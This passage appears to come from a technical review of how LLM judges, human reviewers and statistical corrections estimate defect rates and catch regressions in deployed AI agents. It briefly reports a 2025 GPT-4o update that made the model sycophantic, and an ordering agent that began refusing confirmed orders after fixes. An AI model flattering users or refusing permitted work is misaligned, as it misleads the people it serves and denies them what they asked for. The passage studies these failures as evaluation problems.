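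Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple version of this check for the ordering agent, in which the judge calls the same tool that the agent uses to review the cart. A judge that opens the cart after the conversation sees only what is left in it, and many systems empty the cart once an order goes through. To compare turns, the judge needs a copy of the cart from each turn, so the company has to save those copies during the conversation.

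### Who writes the rules

Assertions also have to suit the product. A rule about open proposals makes sense for a café, but an airline needs rules about fare classes and refunds, and someone may have to update the assertions whenever a policy changes. Cao and colleagues note that two of their six conditions need a written policy, and that no such check covers the unwritten standards that experts apply.

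*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a program that uses a language model to draft the rules from the agent's own instructions, then uses LLM judges to check each run against them. For an airline agent, AgentPex produced 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its steps.

The main AgentPex example shows why people should review the list. A customer asked the agent to find clashing flights and cancel the ones she didn't want. It cancelled the right two and got full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex flagged four messages that combined text with a tool call, four lapses of style, such as saying that an itinerary "now makes more sense", and the agent's failure to look up the bookings again afterwards. The agent's instructions forbade combining text with a tool call, but the requirement to look up the bookings again came from a plan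 that AgentPex had generated. Checking that the cancellation worked could be valuable, but few companies would delay a release over the lapses of style.

### Two repairs that nobody has tested together

Zhang and colleagues propose adding rubric axes and connecting them to the gate. They also propose having the judge assess the whole conversation, with state changes shown beside the messages. They expect the axes to correct the labels on broken guardrails, but they think the judge will need the full conversation and the state changes to catch most of the missed cross-turn defects.

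They tested neither repair, and none of the other studies described here measured how many missed defects each would recover. However, GPT-4o scored higher in *SKG-Eval* when it had the earlier turns, which supports giving the judge a wider view.

Cao and colleagues come closest to testing the new axes, because their judge fails a run that misses any of six conditions. Their results show that such a judge can be precise when it is given the policy and the correct answer. But they didn't compare it with a judge that had fewer conditions, so the benefit of adding axes remains unknown.

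Such a gate would also be strict. In their results, GPT-5 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation in any attempt on only 24%. A company that blocked a release for every violation might never release anything. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, so that an ignored allergy, for example, counts more than an unanswered question.

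Lumivate could test the assertions without generating new conversations. Its reviewers read the tool calls along with the messages, so the logs probably contain enough to rebuild the cart after each turn. Running the assertions on the 100 conversations with 23 known defects would show how many of those defects the assertions catch and how often they fail an order the reviewers considered sound.

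## Estimating the true defect rate from a judge's flags

If a judge reads every conversation an agent has and flags 10% of them, the true share with defects could be much higher, because the judge misses defects, or much lower, because it flags conversations without defects. A company that knows how often the judge makes each mistake can calculate the defect rate from the flag rate. But small errors in those two error rates can change the result a lot, and rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another. Having people read a random sample of the conversations is safer, because it gives a sound estimate however bad the judge is.

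### From flag rate to defect rate

A flag can arise in two ways. The judge catches a defective conversation, or it raises a false alarm on a sound one. Adding the two gives the share of all conversations that it flags:

flag rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

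Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it is now named after them. Its denominator is Youden's J.

If a judge flags 10% of conversations, catches 20% of the defective ones and never raises a false alarm, the defect rate is 10 / 20, or 50%. In 1,000 conversations, 500 would be defective and the judge would have caught 100 of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of defect-free conversations, the defect rate is (10 − 5) / (20 − 5), or 33%, and the 100 flags would consist of 67 real catches and 33 false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimate falls to zero, because the judge would flag 10% of conversations even if none were defective.

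Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to a flag rate of 10%, using the catch rates of 18% to 22% from their ordering-agent study and false-alarm rates from 0% to 5%. This gave an estimated true defect rate of 29% to 56%, so the flag rate would understate it by a factor of three to six. They call this an illustration because they never measured the false-alarm rate and because their catch rates are the share of recurring patterns caught. The formula requires the share of defective conversations or turns caught, whichever unit the flag rate uses.

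They also expect the undercount to be smaller with real customers, because their test scripts were weighted towards the defects that their system handles worst. The assumed false-alarm rates matter at least as much. With a false-alarm rate of 8%, just outside their assumed range, and a 20% catch rate, the estimated defect rate is 17%, less than twice the flag rate.

A judge with a low catch rate can overcount defects if it also raises false alarms, although Zhang and colleagues say that any nonzero flag rate from such a judge is a large undercount. If 2% of conversations are defective, a judge with a 20% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 5.3% of all conversations, more than double the true rate. This judge undercounts only when more than about 6% of conversations are defective.

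### What zero flags can show

If a judge flags nothing, the formula gives a defect rate of zero, or a negative one when the false-alarm rate is above zero. Zhang and colleagues consider this their most important statistical result. They argue that a company whose gate flags no failures can't put any limit on the true defect rate without independent human data.

A company can set an upper limit on the true defect rate if it knows the judge's catch rate from another source, such as a test with planted faults. The judge's real catches can't outnumber its flags, so the true defect rate times the catch rate can't exceed the flag rate. If a judge flags none of 100 rounds, its long-run flag rate could be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of the 95% interval). Dividing that by a catch rate of 20% gives a maximum defect rate of 18.5%. False alarms can't raise this limit, because they could only have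 added flags.

| Known catch rate | Highest prevalence compatible with 0 flags in 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 18.5% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 3.7% or less | No limit |

More rounds tighten the limit. With a 20% catch rate, 1,000 rounds without a flag would bring it down to about 1.9%.

The claim by Zhang and colleagues does hold when the catch rate is unknown or close to zero. This was true at Lumivate, where the gate ignored the judge's scores and notes, so the absence of flags from the gate doesn't limit how high the true defect rate could be.

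A negative estimate can also be a sign that the judge's assumed false-alarm and catch rates are wrong. For example, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate and a higher catch rate should flag at least five conversations in 100 on average. If it flags none, those rates are probably wrong.

### When most flags are false alarms

A judge's precision falls when defects are rare. Ghafouri calculated that if 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of the warnings from the strongest of her six clinical judges would point to real faults. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% would.

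Her figures are consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 2.6% for Gemma 3 27B. If 1% of runs were faulty, a reviewer would have to read about four of the runs it flagged to find one real fault.

The table adds another of her judges and three from Mohammadi, whose agent handled refunds at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi reports precision at 5% prevalence, and the 1% figures are calculated from the same error rates.

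| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 2.6% | 63% | 25% |
| Clinical, gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 27% | 6% |
| Refunds, reply only | 61% | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| Refunds, vote of three answers | 84% | 1% | 82% | 46% |
| Refunds, step-checking | 86% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, at the highest plausible false-alarm rate | 86% | 3.6% | 55% | 19% |

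gpt-oss 120B, the clinical judge with the higher catch rate, would be the worse choice for checking a reliable agent, because at 1% fault prevalence reviewers would have to read about 15 of its flags to find one fault.

The last two rows describe the same judge, whose true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% even though it raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs. At that rate, four in five of its flags would be wrong if 1% of runs were faulty. To show that at least half of its flags would be right, Mohammadi would have needed about 425 sound runs without a false alarm. Collecting sound runs is therefore as important as collecting faulty ones in a test that plants faults.

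False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common rare defects are. Ghafouri's strongest judge would flag 3.4% of runs if 1% had faults and 2.6% if none did. To tell these cases apart, a hospital would need to know the false-alarm rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point. But the 2.6% estimate comes from 5 false alarms in 193 sound runs, and its 95% interval is roughly 1% to 6%.

### Small errors, large corrections

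The correction divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a weak judge magnifies errors. With a 20% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the denominator is 0.15, and each percentage point of error in the flag rate moves the estimate by nearly seven percentage points.

If this judge flags 10 of 100 conversations, the 95% interval for its flag rate is 5.5% to 17.4%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a prevalence of 3% to 83%. With 100 flags in 1,000 conversations, the corrected range is 22% to 47%. Even these ranges assume that the company knows both error rates exactly, but it has usually estimated them from a small set of labelled conversations.

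Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using Chatbot Arena votes in which people compared Claude Opus 4 with three other chat models. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, predicted which answer people had preferred. The researchers used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the judges' error rates, hid the rest, and tried to recover the share of votes that Claude had won.

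The judges' values of Youden's J were between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were, on average, 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they covered most of the range from 0% to 100% and gave almost no information about the true share. The intervals from the uncorrected judge were much narrower, but for some combinations of judge and models they never contained the true share in 1,000 repetitions. These were preference judgments rather than checks for defects, but the arithmetic is the same.

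### Error rates from a different agent

Measuring a judge's error rates takes human labels, and rates measured on one agent may not hold for another, even if the judge can't identify the agent it is checking. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows why. A judge may make more mistakes on long runs or on certain tasks, and agents differ in the runs they produce, so the judge's average error rates can differ between agents too.

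They derive the exact error that results with a large amount of data. Their formula is for success rates. The equivalent for defect rates is:

error in estimated prevalence = [prevalence × (new catch rate − old catch rate) + (1 − prevalence) × (new false-alarm rate − old false-alarm rate)] / (old catch rate − old false-alarm rate)

Suppose a company measured its judge on an old agent and found a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It now uses those figures to correct the judge's flag rates on two new agents. One makes subtler mistakes, and the other has longer conversations that confuse the judge.

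| New agent | True prevalence | Actual catch rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtler mistakes | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Longer conversations | 8% | 80% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

The second agent has fewer defects than the first, but judging by the flags, it appears to have more than three times as many. The false-alarm rate changes less than the catch rate but distorts the comparison more, because most conversations have no defects and any of them can be falsely flagged.

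Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on four partly simulated agents. They gave it the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration runs, so any remaining error came from applying those rates to other agents. For the agent with the largest error, the estimated success rate was off by an average of 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 repetitions ranked the four agents correctly. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that the judge's errors depended on the run, the results show how badly the correction can fail but don't estimate its typical error.

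Their evidence from real agents comes from an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the set of web-agent runs labelled by experts. They did not rerun this analysis, which grouped the runs by length and measured three judges' sensitivity. In this paper, "positive" means success, so sensitivity is the share of successful runs that a judge passed.

| Runs | Successful runs passed | Successful runs wrongly failed |
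|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 84% to 88% | 12% to 16% |
| Longest third, including runs cut off at a limit | 18% to 48% | 52% to 82% |

On long runs, the judges mistook many successes for failures, which raised their false-alarm rates for defects. The figures don't show whether they also missed more defects. The analysis measured the judges' error rates on all the agents but one and used them to correct the remaining agent's success rate. The corrected rates ranged from 9.7 percentage points too high to 18.6 points too low.

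Ameur and colleagues point out that length may not be the cause. For example, long runs may come from harder tasks, where it is less obvious that the agent succeeded. They have planned but not carried out an experiment that would vary how the judge sees a run. The cause matters little to a company that only wants to reuse the error rates, because the rates would be wrong either way.

Error rates measured on a single agent can also become outdated. The false-alarm rate of Mohammadi's reply-only judge fell from 33% to 23% after a software update.

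A possible remedy is to measure the judge separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs in 48 categories, based on length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the new agent's runs fell into categories with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labelled runs, the share was 80%, but the estimated success rate was still off by 7.7 percentage points on average.

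Adding more judges is not a dependable remedy either. In theory, three judges' verdicts are enough to calculate their error rates without human labels, provided their mistakes are independent. But Ameur and colleagues cite evidence that judges' mistakes on the web-agent runs tend to coincide, and Ghafouri's clinical judges also tended to miss the same faults.

### Reading a random sample

A company can avoid these problems by choosing conversations from the new agent at random and having people read them. It may choose some kinds more often than others, as long as it knows each conversation's probability of being chosen and that probability is never zero.

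Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 conversations. The company's reviewers read each flagged conversation with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10. Each conversation they read then stands for two if it was flagged and ten if it was not.

| | Total | Read | Found defective | Each stands for | Estimated defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
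| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 29 | | 130 |

The estimated prevalence is 13%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 18%. The unweighted estimate, 29 of 140 or 21%, is too high because reviewers read a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones. If the reviewers had read only flagged conversations, they would have had no information about the 90 defects that the judge missed.

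The calculation doesn't use the judge's error rates, so changes in those rates can't make it wrong. It also provides new estimates of them. Here the judge caught about 40 of 130 defective conversations (31%) and wrongly flagged about 60 of 870 sound ones (7%).

Ameur and colleagues recommend a refinement called augmented inverse-probability weighting. A statistical model first predicts each conversation's probability of success from the judge's verdict and features such as length. For each conversation that people read, the method subtracts the prediction from their label and divides the result by the probability of choosing that conversation. It then adds these corrections to the predictions and averages over all conversations to get the estimate. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as no conversation's prediction uses its own label.

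In the four-agent simulation, this method was wrong by less than 0.3 percentage points on average for every agent, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. In the simulation with 48 categories, the researchers labelled a random 12% of the new agent's runs, and the typical error was about 2 percentage points. A company can get the narrowest interval by reading more of the runs whose outcome is hardest to predict, but the benefit may be small. In the researchers' test, choosing every run with the same probability produced a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible way of choosing them.

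A company should also decide in advance how many conversations to read. If it recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every conversation and stops when the result looks good, the interval is no longer reliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 such sequences of up to 3,000 runs, and the ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of them. Wider intervals that allow for repeated checking, which they also describe, did so in 99.5%.

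Random sampling doesn't correct for the reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers find only 60% of defective conversations, as one of the ordering agent's two annotators may have done, and raise no false alarms, an estimate of 13% implies a true prevalence of about 22%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to human reviewers.

### How much the judge still helps

When people review a random sample of conversations, the judge's flags serve only to make the estimated defect rate more precise. Chen and colleagues explain how this works with a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge flags 10% of all conversations but 12% of the sample, and reviewers find defects in 15% of the sample. The sample probably contains more than its share of bad conversations, since the judge flagged a higher percentage of it. The judge's flag rate in the sample was three points below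 the defect rate reviewers found, so the method adds three points to the overall flag rate and estimates that 13% of all conversations have defects.

This adjustment counts every flag as a whole defect, which gives a weak judge's flags too much weight. A tuned version, PPI++, shrinks the adjustment more when flags predict defects less well. Chen and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail verdicts and with enough data, no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions. On the Chatbot Arena votes, where all the methods used the same small set of human votes, PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the simpler version and 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

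Their formulas also give the share of human reading a judge can save. If the judge reads far more conversations than people do, that share is the squared correlation between its flags and the true defects. At a prevalence of 33%, a judge with a 20% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would save only about 6% of the reading, even if it read every conversation. Ghafouri's strongest judge would save about half at a prevalence of 5%.

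A company may only need to know whether the defect rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The test converts the limit on defects into a limit on flags, which is the flag rate expected from an agent exactly at the defect limit. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a 10% limit on defects becomes a 12.5% limit on flags. The test then lowers the flag limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so that an agent with a defect rate above 10% has about a 5% chance of passing.

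This allowance can be large. Suppose the agent's true defect rate is 5%, the judge reads 10,000 conversations, and people label 200 others to measure the judge's error rates. Only about 10 of those 200 will be defective, so the estimated catch rate will be rough. Feng and colleagues' formulas would then require a flag rate below about 9.3% for the agent to pass, which gives it about a 62% chance of passing. That chance would be about 84% if the company ignored the judge and used only the 200 human labels.

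Adding 10,000 judged conversations therefore makes this test worse than having no judge. If the company somehow knew the judge's error rates exactly, the agent would almost certainly pass. It would also pass more than 99% of the time if the judge had a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, even with the same 200 labels. (These are approximations, and Feng and colleagues warn that their formulas may be less accurate when failures are rare.)

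In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually did better than this test. They argue that the test is still useful because a company can use it to learn how good its judge is and whether a better one would help. They also advise against choosing a judge and measuring its error rates on the same labelled conversations, since the judge that looks best on a small sample may owe part of its score to chance.

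## The judge as a regression test, and what human review still has to do

A change to an agent can cause a regression, which means it breaks something that used to work or brings back a defect that engineers had already fixed. A *regression test* looks for regressions by rerunning old cases after every change. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company should use its LLM judge as a *regression floor*, a cheap check that known defects haven't returned, which isn't guaranteed to find new ones. They expect it to work on turn-local defects, and they leave the main assessment of quality to people who read transcripts.

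The proposal is sensible, but the study didn't test it, and several defects that Lumivate had already fixed came back without its gate detecting them. Tests of other automatic gates suggest that such gates catch severe regressions easily and small ones rarely. People are also less thorough than the study's phrase "exhaustive human review" suggests. When two annotators read the same conversations, one missed nearly half of the conversations the other flagged.

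### Fixed defects that came back

Lumivate generated its third batch of conversations after a round of fixes. Reviewers found 14 more defect patterns in it, and Zhang and colleagues report that several were regressions of earlier fixes. The gate didn't report these regressions as failures. A working regression test should have caught them, because the company already knew about these defects.

This is little evidence about the judge, because the gate did not use its verdicts. The defects may also have been of a kind that a floor can't catch. Zhang and colleagues don't list which defects returned, but their table of defect types groups three early patterns with three from the third batch: items nobody ordered, confirmation faults and lost proposals. If those are the defects that returned, they all spanned several turns.

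The evidence on defects confined to a single turn is thin too. Zhang and colleagues grade the judge's ability to catch an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language as only "medium", which is low for a check on faults the company has already seen. They add that a simple text search could find some of these defects. If so, ordinary code would be a cheaper and more consistent minimum check than a judge.

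Lumivate's regression ledger was another weakness, because a case became a permanent test only if the judge had marked it down more than once. This rule left out any defect the judge never marked down. To test for those defects, people have to add cases they find in their own reviews.

### What a floor needs

To use an LLM judge as a minimum regression test, a team needs stored cases that once failed, a measured catch rate for each known defect, a limit on false alarms, and a gate that depends on the judge's verdict.

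Suppose an agent once answered an English question in Vietnamese. The company keeps the customer's script and runs it on each new version of the agent. It also keeps the faulty transcript to test the judge. If the judge flags that transcript 20 times out of 20, its catch rate on that transcript is probably at least 84% (the lower end of the 95% interval). Even a judge with an overall catch rate of 20% could pass this test, because it may catch a few defects nearly every time and always miss many others.

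One faulty transcript per defect isn't enough, though, because a judge may catch one wording of a defect and miss another. Mohammadi's step-checking judge always caught one of the invented promises but almost never caught the other three.

Each script also needs several runs, because an agent doesn't behave the same way every time. If a returning defect appears in 30% of runs and the judge catches 90% of those, a single run has a 27% chance of exposing it, and five runs have a 79% chance. If the judge catches only 20% of them, five runs have a 27% chance.

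*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes running each case three to five times and passing it only if every run succeeds. For safety rules, every case must pass. This strictness suits exact checks, but with a judge, a single false alarm can block a release. Suppose a company runs 100 safety cases three times each, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound runs. A version with no defects would have a 95% chance of being blocked by at least one false flag (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound run in 6,000.

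Few companies could show that their judge is this accurate. hamel.dev suggests a final test with 30 to 50 sound examples, but even a judge that correctly passes all 50 examples could have a false-alarm rate of 7%. A simpler solution is to hold the release until a person has read the flagged runs. With 300 runs and a 1% false-alarm rate, that person would read about three wrongly flagged runs per release.

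Practitioners disagree about how long to keep a test case. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* says a company should never drop a failing case to make a release pass, and should retire obsolete cases only after a review. hamel.dev advises running a test less often, or retiring it, once everything passes, especially if the test uses an expensive judge. It makes an exception for serious failures, such as leaking confidential information, which it says to test for before every release. But regression tests are supposed to pass, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says a regression suite should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Cost is therefore a better reason to drop a test than a long run of passes.

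### Gates that researchers tested with deliberate damage

In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed key safety constraints from the prompt of a system that handles support tickets. The share of tickets that passed the policy check fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, and the gate failed both versions. Almost any gate would catch a drop that large. The gate also failed a subtler change to how the system routed tickets, although the policy score fell by only two points on one dataset of 60 tickets. That is about one ticket, so a gate this sensitive might block many sound versions by chance.

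*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. The quality gate stopped a build that handled citations badly, and none of the builds it approved triggered a rollback in later runs. This is weak evidence that the approved builds were sound, because the gate's own criteria seem to have determined what counted as a problem.

Detecting a severe regression may not require a judge. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately damaged some versions of an agent, then compared a full gate that included a judge with a simple record of whether each conversation reached its end. The simple record correlated slightly better with the benchmark's own score (0.87 against 0.80). However, the damage mostly cut conversations short, and such a record would miss a completed conversation that ended with the wrong order.

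Small regressions are harder to detect because they leave the two versions nearly equal. In the same study, the best judge misordered 27 of 87 pairs of nearly equal agents (31%), and averaging four judges produced the same number of errors. Leaving a pair unranked when the gap could be due to chance cut the error rate to 15% of the remaining pairs.

### How many conversations a weak judge needs

Rerunning old cases doesn't show whether defects in general have become more common. For that, a company can compare the judge's flag rates on fresh conversations from the old and new versions. The number of conversations it needs from each version is approximately:

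n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the expected flag rates for the old and new versions. The 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the expected size.

Suppose a new version of an agent raises the share of defective conversations from 5% to 10%. A judge that catches 20% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations would flag 5.75% of the old version's conversations and 6.5% of the new one's. The company would need about 16,000 conversations from each version to detect the difference.

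| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate, old version | Flag rate, new version | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 90% | 0% | 4.5% | 9% | 480 |
| 90% | 5% | 9.25% | 13.5% | 870 |
| 60% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 750 |
| 20% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 20% | 5% | 5.75% | 6.5% | 16,000 |

A 5% false-alarm rate less than doubles the number of conversations for the judge that catches 90% of defects, but multiplies it by seven for the judge that catches 20%.

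A judge may cost little per conversation, but the agent has to produce the conversations first. At the ordering agent's typical 73 seconds each, 32,000 conversations run one after another would take 27 days. Running them in parallel would be faster but wouldn't reduce the cost of the agent's model calls. A person who caught 60% of defects and raised no false alarms would need to read only 1,500 conversations in total. At the pace hamel.dev suggests for a quick check (20 to 50 outputs in 30 minutes), that would take 15 to 38 hours, though full transcripts would probably take longer.

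The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, which they often aren't. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured the resulting false alarms using 8,537 turns from 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent. They randomly split the users into two groups 4,000 times. Both groups had used the same agent, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn as independent reported a difference on at least one of seven measures in 98% of the splits, compared with roughly 28% if the turns really had been independent. One user's turns tend to resemble each other, so a few heavy users can shift a group's average. Grouping the data by user and setting stricter thresholds reduced the false alarms to 4.5%.

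Ren and Ahn then planted faults in one group's records to find the smallest rise that the corrected gate would catch 80% of the time.

| Measure | Normal rate | Smallest rise caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fails to deliver an answer | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Agent names its operating company unprompted | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
| User repeats a request | 13.6% | 18.1 points |

The gate could reliably detect a rise in failures only if they nearly doubled. According to the formula, about 750 turns per group should be enough to detect a rise of that size, but Ren and Ahn had about 4,300 per group. The difference arises because turns from the same user are similar and the thresholds were stricter. These measures also came from fixed rules rather than an LLM judge, whose misses and false alarms would make small changes even harder to detect. The gate has not yet been tested on a real release.

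The judge's error rates can differ between two versions of one agent, just as they can between different agents, and this makes comparing the versions misleading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calls this version-dependent judge error.

### Faults that nobody had a test for

In March and April 2026, three changes made the coding agent Claude Code worse for some users, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was a prompt instruction to keep replies short, which had shown no regression in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Running the broader set before release would probably have revealed the problem.

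Another change was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug, and finding the cause took over a week. It was partly a cross-turn fault, since a repeated answer looks normal to anyone who hasn't seen the first one. A test script would have triggered it only if it included a long pause.

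The remaining change made the agent reason less by default. Internal tests had correctly shown slightly worse results, but the company underestimated how much users would mind.

OpenAI described a similar miss in 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please users. Its offline tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no release test measured it. In human review, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but this warning was vague, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

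In these cases, a more accurate judge running the same tests might not have helped, because the tests didn't check for the right fault. But a judge can sometimes report faults that nobody has named. The ordering agent's judge wrote notes about confirmation faults even though its rubric didn't cover them. A company could let its judge write such notes and have people read a sample.

### How much the reviewers missed

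Zhang and colleagues say that human review found every serious cross-turn defect in their data, but this was guaranteed because they listed a defect only if human review confirmed it. Comparing two reviewers gives a better idea of what people miss. The table shows how their two annotators labelled the same 80 rounds.

| | Second annotator flagged | Second annotator passed |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flagged | 8 | 7 |
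| First annotator passed | 1 | 64 |

If each annotator's flags are treated as the truth for the other, the first annotator found 8 of the second's 9 (89%), and the second found 8 of the first's 15 (53%). The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide: 57% to 98% for the first annotator and 30% to 75% for the second. Both rates are still well above the 22% that the study reports for the judge on recurring patterns, although that figure uses a different unit.

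They agreed on 72 of the 80 rounds, and chance alone would have produced about 59.4 agreements. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, so here it is (72 − 59.4) / (80 − 59.4) = 0.61, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.83.

A kappa of 0.61, which researchers often call "substantial", measures how consistently annotators agree, not how many defects they find. Two annotators who overlooked the same defects would have a high kappa. Here, nearly all the disagreements were over real defects that one annotator had missed, so the annotators seem to have differed more in what they noticed than in their standards.

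Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can also estimate the total number of defective rounds from the overlap between the two annotators. The estimate is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17, barely more than the 16 that at least one annotator flagged. But the method assumes that the annotators miss defects independently. If both tend to overlook subtle defects, the true number is higher.

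An "exhaustive" review, in which someone reads every conversation, can therefore still miss defects. A single analyst found the 23 defects in the 100-round batch. If that analyst's catch rate was between 53% and 89%, the true number would be between 26 and 43. This estimate may be too high, because a recurring fault gives a reader several chances to notice it. Someone who notices a fault in 53% of the affected conversations has a 98% chance of noticing it at least once in five such conversations. Human review can therefore be good at finding recurring faults while missing many individual cases, provided the reader misses them through lapses of attention and not through an inability to recognize that kind of fault.

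hamel.dev recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say on quality, which avoids conflicting standards. But one person's labels can't reveal what that person missed. A second reader for part of the sample would help, and the expert could still settle any disputes.

People also review slowly, and Anthropic lists fatigue and uneven coverage among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. A judge can read every conversation, so it is useful for choosing which ones people should read.

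### Choosing what people read

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends a conversation to human review if it is high-risk, gets a low score, leaves the judge uncertain or produces clearly different results in different languages. Advani's text classifier was better than an LLM judge at identifying which runs people should read, but the advantage was clear only in domains where the classifier had labelled examples.

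hamel.dev advises including some random conversations in every batch, to find faults that the signals miss. Its authors suggest reading at least 100 fresh conversations every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones each week in between. They describe their advice as opinion, but it is possible to estimate what a random sample would find. Suppose a new defect affects 2% of conversations, and a reviewer notices it in 60% of those. Reading 100 random conversations would have a 70% chance of finding it, while reading 15 would have a 17% chance. A small weekly sample is therefore better for following up on warnings than for discovering rare defects.

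People also have to check the judge itself. hamel.dev recommends using a separate judge for each type of failure, with 100 to 200 labelled examples per judge, and holding back 40% to 45% of those examples for a final test. If that test includes 50 failures and the judge catches 45, its true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%, which is precise enough to rule out a judge that misses most defects. *SSCBench* gives some support for narrow judges. Its judge caught more when the prompt described exactly what to look for, although it also flagged many runs it should have passed.

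Anthropic's engineers say that occasional human review is enough once the automatic checks are robust, but also that they don't trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. An example from their own work supports the more cautious position. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several problems with the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the company fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

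### From a finding to a test

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also advises testing both when an agent should do something and when it shouldn't. Lumivate needed both when its fixes for unconfirmed orders made the agent refuse confirmed ones.

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation* proposes recording each failure, repairing it and running a batch of regression tests before closing the case. The paper says it has not yet shown that this cycle improves an agent.

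For defects that depend on earlier turns, hamel.dev suggests replaying all but the last turn of a real conversation and letting the new version of the agent continue. For the customer who asked for a flat white and got a latte, the company would save the first three turns, restore the cart with the flat white in it, and send the customer's request to confirm. Code would then check that the new version orders one flat white. This tests for a cross-turn defect without a judge, because someone has already worked out which turns to compare. A regression floor can therefore cover cross-turn defects as well as the turn-local ones that Zhang and colleagues suggest, as long as the defects are already known. The replay would also miss any new fault in the first three turns, because the old version wrote those replies.
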